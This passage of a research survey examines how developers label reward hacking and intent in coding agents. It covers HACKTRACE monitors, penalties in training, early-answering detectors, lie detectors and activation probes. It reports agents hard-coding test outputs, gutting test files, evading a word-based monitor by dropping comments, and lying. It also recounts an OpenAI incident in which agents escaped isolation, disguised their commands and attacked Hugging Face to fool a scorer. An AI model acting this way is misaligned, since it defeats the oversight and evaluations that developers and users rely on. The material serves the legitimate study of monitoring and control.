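GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of them. It saw the problem, the original and final tests, a structural comparison of the two, the final program and the test results, but no chain of thought. Let *A* be the statement that the final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the test inputs or a way around the evaluation. Let *G* be the statement that the program passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one. Writing **1**[ ] for a number that is 1 if the statement in the brackets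 is true and 0 otherwise, the two labels are

*y*_attempt = **1**[*A*]  and  *y*_success = **1**[*A*] × **1**[*G*].

The attempt label is 1 whenever the agent tried a shortcut, even if the shortcut didn't work. An agent that guts the tests but still fails gets a 1 for the attempt and a 0 for success. In 150 episodes, the agent's shortcut was good enough to pass the hidden tests, and those episodes get the same two labels.

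Jiang and colleagues then trained several monitors on each kind of label. They scored the monitors by comparing only episodes on the same problem, so that a monitor couldn't do well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. Where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on successes ranked attempts with an AUC of between 0.133, which is far worse than guessing, and 0.650. Monitors trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998.

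Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in this version's test set counted as successes, so training on success labels taught monitors to treat most cheating as harmless. These monitors could tell a successful cheat from an honest pass, but they were at or below chance at telling a failed cheat from an honest failure. Removing the failed cheats from the training data helped only partly. When the agent couldn't edit the tests, about 79% of attempts succeeded and the choice of label mattered much less, with some monitors reaching an AUC of about 0.99 with either type of label.

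Nearly all the successes in the training data came from the version with locked tests, so the monitors trained on successes might have done badly just because they had seen few examples of tampering. Jiang and colleagues checked this by training only on episodes with editable tests, with 294 positive examples of each kind. The two monitors they compared scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on attempts, and 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on successes. The result also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with scores of 0.84–0.995 when trained on attempts and 0.45–0.70 when trained on successes.

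### How good the attempt labels are

All these scores depend on GPT-5.4's labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro independently labeled 107,035 episodes from earlier collections, and its labels matched GPT-5.4's on whether there was a shortcut in 95.9% of them. A human annotator who couldn't see GPT-5.4's labels agreed with 97.0% of them in a sample of 305. In two of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.4 had called a program hard-coded because it always printed the same output, although that output was correct for every input. Five involved edits to the test file that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, and Jiang and colleagues describe the audit as a check on the labels rather than a measurement of their error rate.

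The choice of which episodes to judge caused a larger error. At first, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge only episodes in which the agent had passed the visible tests or changed them, and they left out very short programs. A random sample of 1,000 unjudged episodes with editable tests contained 104 shortcuts. In 99 of them, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no program. Judging the skipped episodes more fully added 8,413 attempts to the dataset. Jiang and colleagues then labeled the remaining 36,661 episodes "honest" by rule, and the sample suggests that about one in 180 of those labels is wrong.

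Even an accurate attempt label does not establish intent here, because the prompts invited the cheating. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the version with locked tests added that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed both statements from the locked-test prompt, the share of episodes with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%, so most of the agents that took shortcuts with locked tests had done what the prompt allowed. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" produced no such drop, and 19.5% of episodes still contained a shortcut, but that prompt still said the agent could edit both files.

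The labels also describe only the final files. If an agent hard-codes the answers and then replaces them with a proper program, the episode is labeled honest.

### A penalty based on attempt labels

Jiang and colleagues developed a monitor that reads the agent's internal numerical states while it writes the code. Combined with simple features of the final files, it reached an AUC of 0.997 and added about 8 milliseconds per episode. They then used a version that reads only the internal states as a penalty in reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward for an episode was

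*R* − λψ,

where *R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing programs were cheats, and only 5–8% of all attempts were honest passes. With the penalty weight λ at 2 or 10, cheats fell to 1–5% of passing programs, and honest passes rose to 27–32% of attempts. With λ at 0.5, the penalty did not help, and 81% of passing programs were still cheats. The monitor worked in those runs, giving an average score of 0.88 to cheats that passed and 0.16 to attempts that failed the tests. But at those average scores, a cheat earned a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failure earned −0.08. With the same scores and λ at 10, the cheat would earn −7.8 and the failure −1.6.

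Penalties based on other monitors also went wrong. A classifier that looked at which words appeared in the final files had an AUC of 0.96 on the passing programs early in training. By step 240 its AUC had fallen to 0.14, and the model had mostly stopped writing comments. Nearly half of the passing programs in the later part of training were cheats. In the original dataset, 93% of the cheating programs written with locked tests had a comment naming the shortcut, so the classifier had relied on the model's admissions, much like a monitor that reads the chain of thought. A judge that reads the files could also rely on comments, but GPT-5.4 still recognised the shortcuts without them.

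The other failure came from incomplete labels. One penalty used a monitor that read the model's internal states while the model answered a question about whether it had responded truthfully. When Jiang and colleagues trained this monitor on the labels from before the 8,413 attempts were added, it penalised honest programs too, and many runs ended with the model submitting empty files. Only 6% of attempts in the last hundred steps were honest passes, compared with 26% after they retrained the monitor on the completed labels. The comparison used only 8 and 11 training runs, and the runs varied a lot.

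Hidden tests also became an unreliable sign of cheating in the trained models once cheating was rare. Under the strong penalties, GPT-5.4 judged about a tenth of all attempts honest even though they passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Passing cheats made up less than 1.5% of attempts, so a developer who labelled every program with that pattern a cheat would be wrong most of the time. These results come from one small model and at most 360 training steps, so they don't rule out that a larger model would learn to evade the penalty in a longer run.

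### The date function under each check

The same checks apply to the agent that had to count the days between two dates, with two new episodes. In one, the agent finds the hidden tests and copies those answers into its table as well. In the other, it knows that 1900 was not a leap year but leaves the rule out because it expects no test to cover it. For the impossible task, suppose that one visible test can be passed only with a wrong answer and that the agent otherwise behaves as before.

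| Episode | Shortcut intended? | Hidden tests | Impossible task | Judge reading the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Mistyped table | Yes | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| Table with the hidden answers too | Yes | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Leap-year rule left out on purpose | Yes | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Leap-year bug | No | Flagged | Cleared | Cleared |
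| Misread instruction | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Comparing the test files before and after would find nothing in any of these episodes, because the agent never touches them.

A judge who reads the files does best, since the judge can recognise a table of answers whether it fails the tests or passes them all. But the two leap-year programs could be identical, even though one agent made a mistake and the other took a shortcut. The programs would then get the same test results, and a judge would have to give them the same verdict. Similarly, an agent that misreads the instruction and thinks the user wants a hard-coded table writes the same code as one that is cheating. More tests or a better judge wouldn't distinguish the agents in either case.

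Many tasks have no hidden test for checking the outcome. If the user asks for a memo on how the company should count contract days, the outcome check is just a judge's opinion of how well the memo reads and whether it contains errors. An agent that writes what it expects a grader to like may produce much the same memo as one that is trying to help.

### A known act and an uncertain motive

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 raised the question of motive on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

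Nobody disputes that the attack took place. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although the obvious motive would be to steal the answers. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

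The best argument for this conclusion is that the agents could produce the flag for any of their tasks before the attack began on 11 July. They had worked out how within hours of setting up their message board on 8 July. A wish to obtain the answers therefore doesn't explain the attack. This reasoning applies the counterfactual test of Ward and colleagues to a situation that arose by itself. It isn't conclusive, since a stolen solution might also have shown an agent how to make its cheating look legitimate.

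The agents' messages and reasoning point to a different motive. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they started several large projects to deceive it, and the attack grew out of one of them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting the flag. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule would find the attack pointless. It makes sense only given what the agents believed, which no test of the outcome could have revealed.

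The conclusion is about the group and doesn't give an intent label for each of the 700 agents. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others, so they can't have been acting only for their own score. Many worked on assignments from other agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

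The records were also imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had disguised some of its commands, so the log showed a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators saw were small, but an outcome check that relies on such a log would evaluate the false command instead of the real one. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and some of the communication was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

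According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this should establish, among other things, whether the agent actively deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Even a complete record of the incident couldn't show the last of these, because it would cover only the circumstances that occurred.

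## Can intent be established by changing the model's situation?

A developer can often find out what an agent would have done in other circumstances by changing something and running the agent again. The record of the original episode can't show this. If the agent stops taking a shortcut when the shortcut is no longer rewarded, then by the definition of Ward and colleagues the reward was among its reasons for taking it. Like an outcome check, this doesn't rely on the chain of thought. But such an experiment measures how often agents behave in a certain way under each condition, and those rates are hard to turn into a label for one episode.

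### Closing the loophole or removing the reward

The simplest experiment is to close the loophole. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, hardening the environment cut the share of episodes with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Stronger barriers around the evaluation had the largest effect, followed by tighter limits on which files the agent could reach. The agents' success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), so they seem to have rarely needed the loopholes.

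Closing the loophole helps a developer who wants less cheating, but it reveals little about intent. An agent that used the loophole by accident, or because it thought the user wouldn't mind, also can't use it once it is closed. Leaving the loophole open and removing the reason to use it is more informative. In the date-counting task, promising full marks for any submission would remove a cheating agent's reason to copy the answers, but an agent that misread the instruction would still supply its table.

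Experiments suggest that what a shortcut achieves affects whether models take it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help, and they seldom broke it. Making the shortcut more useful, or necessary for success, led to more violations than raising the stakes of the task did. The study presents this as support for the idea that incentives partly cause the violations, though it found no direct evidence of agents planning coherently against their users.

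In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment at AISI. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a model reviewing transcripts from copies of itself could recommend deployment despite signs of reward hacking. They varied 12 features of these situations independently and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

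One of the features, "action efficacy", was whether the misbehaviour would achieve its intended outcome, which is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose. Others included the date of the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text. To separate their effects, the researchers fitted the formula

*P*(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))),

where *b* sets the base rate for a given model and environment, and *c*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ) is the contribution of feature *i* at its current setting. A contribution of log 2, or about 0.69, doubles the odds of misbehaviour. That would raise a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

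Järviniemi and colleagues classed six of the features as strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They explained the misbehaviour about as well as the other six features did. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with humans' goals, telling the model not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Action efficacy did not have one of the largest effects. A developer who assumed that all the misbehaviour was aimed at its apparent result would therefore probably mislabel some of it.

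### Comparisons that mislead

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer comparisons over raw rates because a raw rate is consistent with too many explanations. If a model resists being shut down in a carefully designed scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be manipulative enough to make it do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario helps distinguish these explanations.

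The comparison can still mislead if the researcher designs the scenario by searching for misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions and had to change the scenarios until some appeared. They call the resulting danger circular analysis. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt that rewards cheating, with 20 runs of each, and the true cheating rate is 5% in all of them. The version with the most cheating will probably show at least three cases in its 20 runs, or 15%. If the developer keeps that version, removes the reward and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the reward will seem to have caused the difference.

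Rerunning the chosen version with the reward still in place would detect this kind of luck. But the chosen wording might work only in combination with the reward. The fall would then be real, but it would not support a general conclusion about the model. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models.

A change can also affect more than the developer meant it to. In a *Countdown-Code* experiment, the training prompt explained that the model could override the checking function so that it always returned "true". Two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with this text in the prompt and almost never without it. The text described the loophole and how to use it, but the models could also have read it as permission, and the drop in hacking doesn't show which of these mattered.

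Even a clean comparison may identify a cause unrelated to any aim. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

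The names clearly caused the error, but that does not show that Gemma was aiming at anything. To test intent, an experiment has to change what the behaviour would achieve. Changing some other feature of the prompt shows only that the behaviour depends on that feature.

### From a group of episodes to one episode

Suppose a developer gives an agent three programming tasks, each with a different flaw in its tests. The agent attempts each task 100 times when cheating can raise its score and 100 times when the developer promises full marks for any submission. The developer counts how many submissions are tables of copied answers.

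| Task | Tables when cheating pays | Tables when full marks are certain | Tables that depended on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | At least 30 of 40 |
| B | 98 | 1 | At least 97 of 98 |
| C | 40 | 38 | At least 2 of 40 |

On task A, about 10 runs in 100 would produce a table without the incentive, so the incentive caused at least 30 of the 40 tables. The developer can be confident that the agent tends to cheat on this task for the score. But the experiment doesn't show which 30 tables the incentive caused. If the developer labels all 40 as intentional cheating, up to 10 labels will be wrong, and those could be for episodes in which the agent misread the instruction.

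Task C produced as many tables as task A when cheating was rewarded, but most of them could be honest. The figure of 2 is a minimum, because some agents that would otherwise have worked properly might hand in a quick table to get the promised full marks. On task B, the rates are so close to 100% and 0% that the label for almost every episode is reliable.

A developer who wants labels for single episodes should therefore look for tasks like B. METR did this by keeping only maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, and Drori and colleagues did it by picking the correct answers at random. Combining the results of different tasks before comparing them would lose this information, because a mixture of tasks in which the agent always cheats and tasks in which it never does can have the same average cheating rate as 100 copies of task A.

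Karvonen and colleagues' system samples 30 responses to each prompt. They count an edit as having changed the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having made no difference if it moves by at most 15. They leave out anything in between as uncertain. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a shift of 10 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 50.

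They also remove edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as the name a story gives a character. The language model running the investigation also explains each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured rates as labels because many of the explanations are probably partly wrong. An investigation with 5 to 15 experiments costs roughly $1–2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. That is affordable for a few thousand prompts but expensive for the hundreds of thousands of episodes in a dataset like *HACKTRACE*.

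A developer who already has a single suspicious episode can start the experiment from it. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) generates variations on one recorded run. In its traffic example, an expert asks what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier or the road conditions had been different. Each question becomes a new run in a mathematical model of the situation. The paper also proposes ways to generate the variations automatically, since thinking of them is a lot of work for an expert.

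With a coding agent, the developer could restore the files and the transcript to the moment before the agent wrote the table, change the reward, and let the agent continue many times. This gives rates for that moment, which are more relevant than rates for the whole task. But the transcript up to that point may already commit the agent to writing a table regardless of the reward. Restarting from an earlier point avoids this, although the new runs then have less in common with the suspicious one.

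### Testing monitors with known causes

Developers can use the same experiments to test monitors. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, uses three kinds of evaluation, which differ in where the correct answer comes from. In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without the change. The monitor has to detect the change's effect. A process evaluation uses tasks with few possible routes to the answer, so the researchers know what the model must have worked out along the way. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to judge something the researchers can check in the output, such as whether the code cheats on its tests.

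OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags a random half scores 0.25. By this measure, METR's o3 detector would score about 0.96. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not materially reduce monitorability.

Only the intervention evaluations show what caused an answer. The outcome-property evaluations have the same weakness as any outcome check. Interventions can be useful even when the chain of thought is available. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their system to reasoning models, it found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the visible reasoning.

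### Cutting the reasoning short

A developer can also change the situation by interrupting the model's reasoning. If the model would give the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after twenty, the other nineteen probably didn't produce the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this test, called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason about multiple-choice questions, cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. They measured how often these answers matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

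The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues summarised each task by the area over the curve, which is 0 if the model always gives its final answer from the start and gets larger the later it settles on it. The algebra problems scored 0.44 and the easiest science questions 0.02. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers instead inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue.

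On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than the one with 175 billion did. A large model can often answer an easy question without any reasoning, and the text it writes before answering then explains an answer that was already settled. Lanham and colleagues point out that such an explanation may still be accurate, and that reasoning the model does depend on may still be misleading. They had no independent way to determine how the model reached its answers.

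Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned early answering into a detector for reward hacking. Their method, TRACE, rests on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. It cuts the chain of thought at several points, forces the model to answer and records the average reward that those answers would earn, including any reward from the loophole. If *r*(*s*) is the average reward after a share *s* of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve,

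∫₀¹ *r*(*s*) d*s*.

Suppose a cheating model's forced answers earn 0.8 on average with no reasoning, and 1 after a quarter of the reasoning and at every later point. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.98. An honest model whose answers earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at the same five points has an area of about 0.33. TRACE flags an episode if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

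Wang and colleagues trained small open models on tasks with planted loopholes. Some maths problems had the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number. Some programming tasks came with a solution that the model was told not to use, and others gave a high reward to any program containing the word "else".

The researchers created the labels for testing TRACE by changing these situations again. If the loophole was a hint, they replaced it with a wrong one and counted the episode as a hack if the model then failed. If the loophole was in the checker, they scored the same response with a correct checker. The wrong hint is a strict test of whether the model follows hints, but it can mislead a model that would have solved the problem without a hint. Like other hint experiments, it doesn't establish intent.

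TRACE had higher F1 scores than monitors that read the full chain of thought. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. On maths problems with a hint, TRACE scored close to 1 for a model with 3 billion parameters, while a monitor 24 times the model's size levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only about a quarter of the maths problems contained a hint, TRACE's score still rose above 0.8 soon after the model learned to hack.

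TRACE was also good at catching models that exploited the negative-number loophole. These models often reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so their chains of thought looked almost the same as honest ones. But when Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced the models to answer, the answers were already negative. TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. When the researchers grouped episodes by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the groups, it identified the leaked problem numbers.

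TRACE needs a chain of thought to cut short. One small model learned to skip its reasoning on the "else" tasks, so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison. TRACE also works poorly on tasks the model can solve or guess without reasoning. If training makes a model write long explanations of things it already knows, honest episodes will also get higher scores. If the original model already cheats, the threshold will be too high. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for a high TRACE score would learn to evade the test.

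### Commitment to the model's own answer

TRACE needs a scorer that can check the forced answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, avoid this by comparing each forced answer with the answer the model itself gives at the end. Let *c*(*t*) be the share of forced answers that match this final answer after the first *t* of the *T* word-fragments in the chain of thought. The self-commitment latency is

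τ(θ) = the smallest *t*/*T* at which *c*(*t*) ≥ θ.

The researchers made the model answer five times after every 30 tokens of reasoning. They set the threshold θ at 0.8, so the model counted as committed once four of the five answers matched its final answer. A latency of 0.7 means the model needed 70% of its reasoning to reach that point.

Shen and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 50 school maths problems, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency was 0.73 without the hint and 0.03 with it. Latency separated the runs with hints from those without with an AUC of 0.88, which rose to 0.93 on the 40 problems that the model solved both times. On those 40, a measure of how uncommitted the model was over the whole chain of thought had an AUC of 0.98.

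The researchers had expected honest reasoning to show more backtracking, with the model moving towards its final answer and then away from it. That measure had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Honest reasoning stood out because the model committed to its answer late, and it rarely changed course visibly along the way.

Early commitment is weaker evidence of cheating than these figures suggest, because the hint stayed in the prompt whenever Shen and colleagues forced an answer. A model that ignores the hint and works through the problem honestly may well give the hinted answer if interrupted after one sentence, since it has nothing better yet. It would then look committed from the start, although it would have reached the answer by its own work if left alone. The test measures whether the answer was available early, and the labels in this experiment record which prompt the model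 received, so neither shows that the model used the hint.

Other errors are easier to spot. On easy problems, the model sometimes committed early with or without a hint. In the four episodes in which it had the hint and still answered wrongly, it mostly committed late, as an honest model would. Shen and colleagues therefore treat early commitment as a reason to look more closely at an episode, not as proof of hacking, and suggest comparing the episode with honest runs on similar tasks. That comparison would not settle the date-counting case, because a model that knows how to write a calendar function might decide to write one as quickly as another decides to copy three answers.

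### Telling the model to cheat

It would be much simpler to create episodes in which the intent is known. A developer can instruct a model to cheat or deceive in some episodes and use an ordinary prompt to collect honest ones, so the intent doesn't have to be inferred. The main question is whether a monitor that recognises instructed misbehaviour also recognises misbehaviour that a model comes to without instructions.

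*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a classifier that reads a model's internal states detected lies much better when the models had been instructed to lie. The AUC for separating lies from truthful answers was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for uninstructed ones. At the threshold the researchers used in training, the classifier flagged 9% of uninstructed lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% from one with 70 billion.

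The study does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But testing a monitor only on instructed examples can mislead, since this detector would have looked nearly perfect on such a test. Lying also differs from reward hacking, where a hard-coded table may look much the same whether or not somebody asked for it. The agent could still have arrived at the table by a different process, because an agent following an instruction does not need to search for the loophole or decide whether using it is acceptable.

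*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains detectors on spontaneous deception and tests them on instructed deception, then does the reverse, because testing in only one direction can miss failures in the other. It also separates fabrication from omission, since earlier research found that a model can represent different types of deception differently.

Training a model to cheat removes the need to instruct it to cheat, but doesn't guarantee that it intends to. The Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* may have learned to respond to the text about the loophole and nothing more general.

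### Why certain examples of deception are hard to find

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to test a detector for strategic deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They illustrate the difficulty with animals. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs in order to give an opponent a false belief.

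A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. This is the same kind of experiment as removing the reward for a shortcut, and they recommend it for language models too. But a prompt that changes a model's situation can also change what the model believes or lead it to role-play.

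An experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how this can happen. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, hoping to produce a lie that would be easy to label. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and only convincing evidence or prompts similar to those used to break a model's safety training got it to say otherwise. When they instead instructed it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the role as soon as they told it to stop roleplaying. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case its answer was honest.

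In another test, from an early version of a lie-detection dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which would normally count as a lie because the model can answer such questions correctly in other contexts. But it then often explained that it had done so deliberately to frustrate the user's plan, which a model trying to mislead him would be unlikely to reveal. Smith and colleagues think a conflict between refusing and following the format instruction is a more likely explanation than an intent to deceive.

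Labels can also miss deception. MASK, the benchmark with the secret service agent, judges an answer by whether it contradicts one chosen fact. In one scenario, an assistant works for a church whose staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they know. The model said yes, but it made up reassuring details, saying that the problem was minor and confined to areas completely separate from the sanctuary, and that a pest control company was dealing with it. MASK labelled the answer honest because the model had admitted that the staff knew.

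Smith and colleagues trace these problems to a gap in what researchers know about models. An observer who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes from what it does. This works fairly well because most animals want food, safety and a mate. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, and the same action fits many combinations of the two.

This method works better for reward hacking than for deception, because the developer controls the reward and can check whether the model's behaviour follows it. But the model's beliefs remain a problem. An agent that doubts the promise of full marks will keep copying the answers, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it wasn't cheating for the score. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on a belief about the scorer that seems to have been false, and changing the real scoring rule would not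 have affected them unless they had learned of the change.

### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels and find each useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and telling a lie requires making one. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a statement made while playing a role should count.

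Another approach is to train a belief into the model by fine-tuning it on invented documents that treat the belief as true. When this works, the researchers know what the model believes and can label any statement to the contrary as a lie. The training sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible, so the researchers have to check whether the model holds it, as they would for any other belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence they would use to check. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

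Realistic settings are useful for studying agents because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. But each episode also has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. Smith and colleagues still consider reward hacking in complex environments one of the more promising subjects, because it may give better examples of goal-directed deception than a short conversation. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody could confirm this without labelled examples of strategic deception.

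In one proposal from Smith and colleagues, two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and one of them gets a lie detector. Without the detector, each should win half the time. If the player with the detector wins more often, the detector must be giving it useful information, and nobody has to label individual statements as lies to show this. The detector might only have learned to recognise a role in which players usually lie, such as the werewolf in the party game of that name, so it would also have to work in related games. Smith and colleagues also found that current models may struggle to lie in such games without writing out their reasoning. An opponent allowed to read that reasoning would probably spot the lies without a detector.

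## Can probes of the model's internal activations supply the labels?

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. It can score a single episode without rerunning the agent. It might also separate two agents that wrote identical programs for different reasons, which checking the files cannot do. But a developer has to train the probe on labelled episodes, and it will learn whatever those labels record.

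### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments), and each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. Each layer updates these numbers using the tokens that came before, and the model uses the last layer's numbers to choose the next token. The activations can therefore contain information that the model has computed but never writes down.

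The usual probe is a logistic regression. Write *h* for the activations at one token in one layer. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))).

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, the probe's weights were 1, 0.5 and −2, and *b* was 0.5. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding *b* gives 1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.73. Training sets the weights and *b* so that scores are close to 1 on episodes labelled "cheating" and close to 0 on those labelled "honest". Running the probe takes very little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

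An episode can run to thousands of tokens, each with a score in every layer the probe reads, but the developer needs a single number for the whole episode. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) averages the scores over the tokens and then over the layers. It uses only the tokens in the chain of thought if the model writes one, and those in the answer otherwise. Before computing the scores, it passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them so that only a few numbers are nonzero at a time.

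Averaging a probe's scores over a whole episode can hide a short signal. If an agent copies three answers within 8 tokens that score 0.9 each, and the other 592 tokens score 0.02, the average is only about 0.03. One of the probes that Jiang and colleagues trained for *HACKTRACE* averages only the eight highest token scores, which would give 0.9 here. But an honest agent that briefly considers copying the answers and decides against it may also produce eight high scores, so this rule could wrongly flag it.

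The signal also appears at different points in different models. In Wilhelm and colleagues' experiments, scores for Llama-3.1-8B started high and declined over the chain of thought, while scores for Qwen2.5-7B rose towards the end. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that a probe that reads the activations only at the start could miss a plan formed halfway through, because a reasoning model does much of its thinking while it writes.

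### Thresholds and rare cheating

To turn scores into labels, the developer has to choose a threshold. Wilhelm and colleagues flag an episode if its score is at least 0.5. That threshold makes sense if cheating is about as common in use as it was in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of cheating and honest episodes, but only one episode in 100 involves cheating in practice. The developer then has to divide the odds implied by each score by 99. A score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of cheating, and the score has to reach 0.99 for the chance to be 50%.

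The developer can instead fix the false positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the developer could run the probe on, say, 1,000 honest episodes and set the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. Even at this rate, most of the episodes the probe flags can be honest. The table shows the results for 10,000 episodes if the probe also catches 90% of the cheating.

| Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Share of flags that are false |
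|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | about 500 | 98% |

The cheating rate in the top row is close to the rates AISI found in its hacking exercises. In the middle row, more than five out of six "cheating" labels are wrong, although the probe's recall and false positive rate are the same in every row. You couldn't detect this problem from the probe's AUC either, because AUC doesn't depend on how common cheating is.

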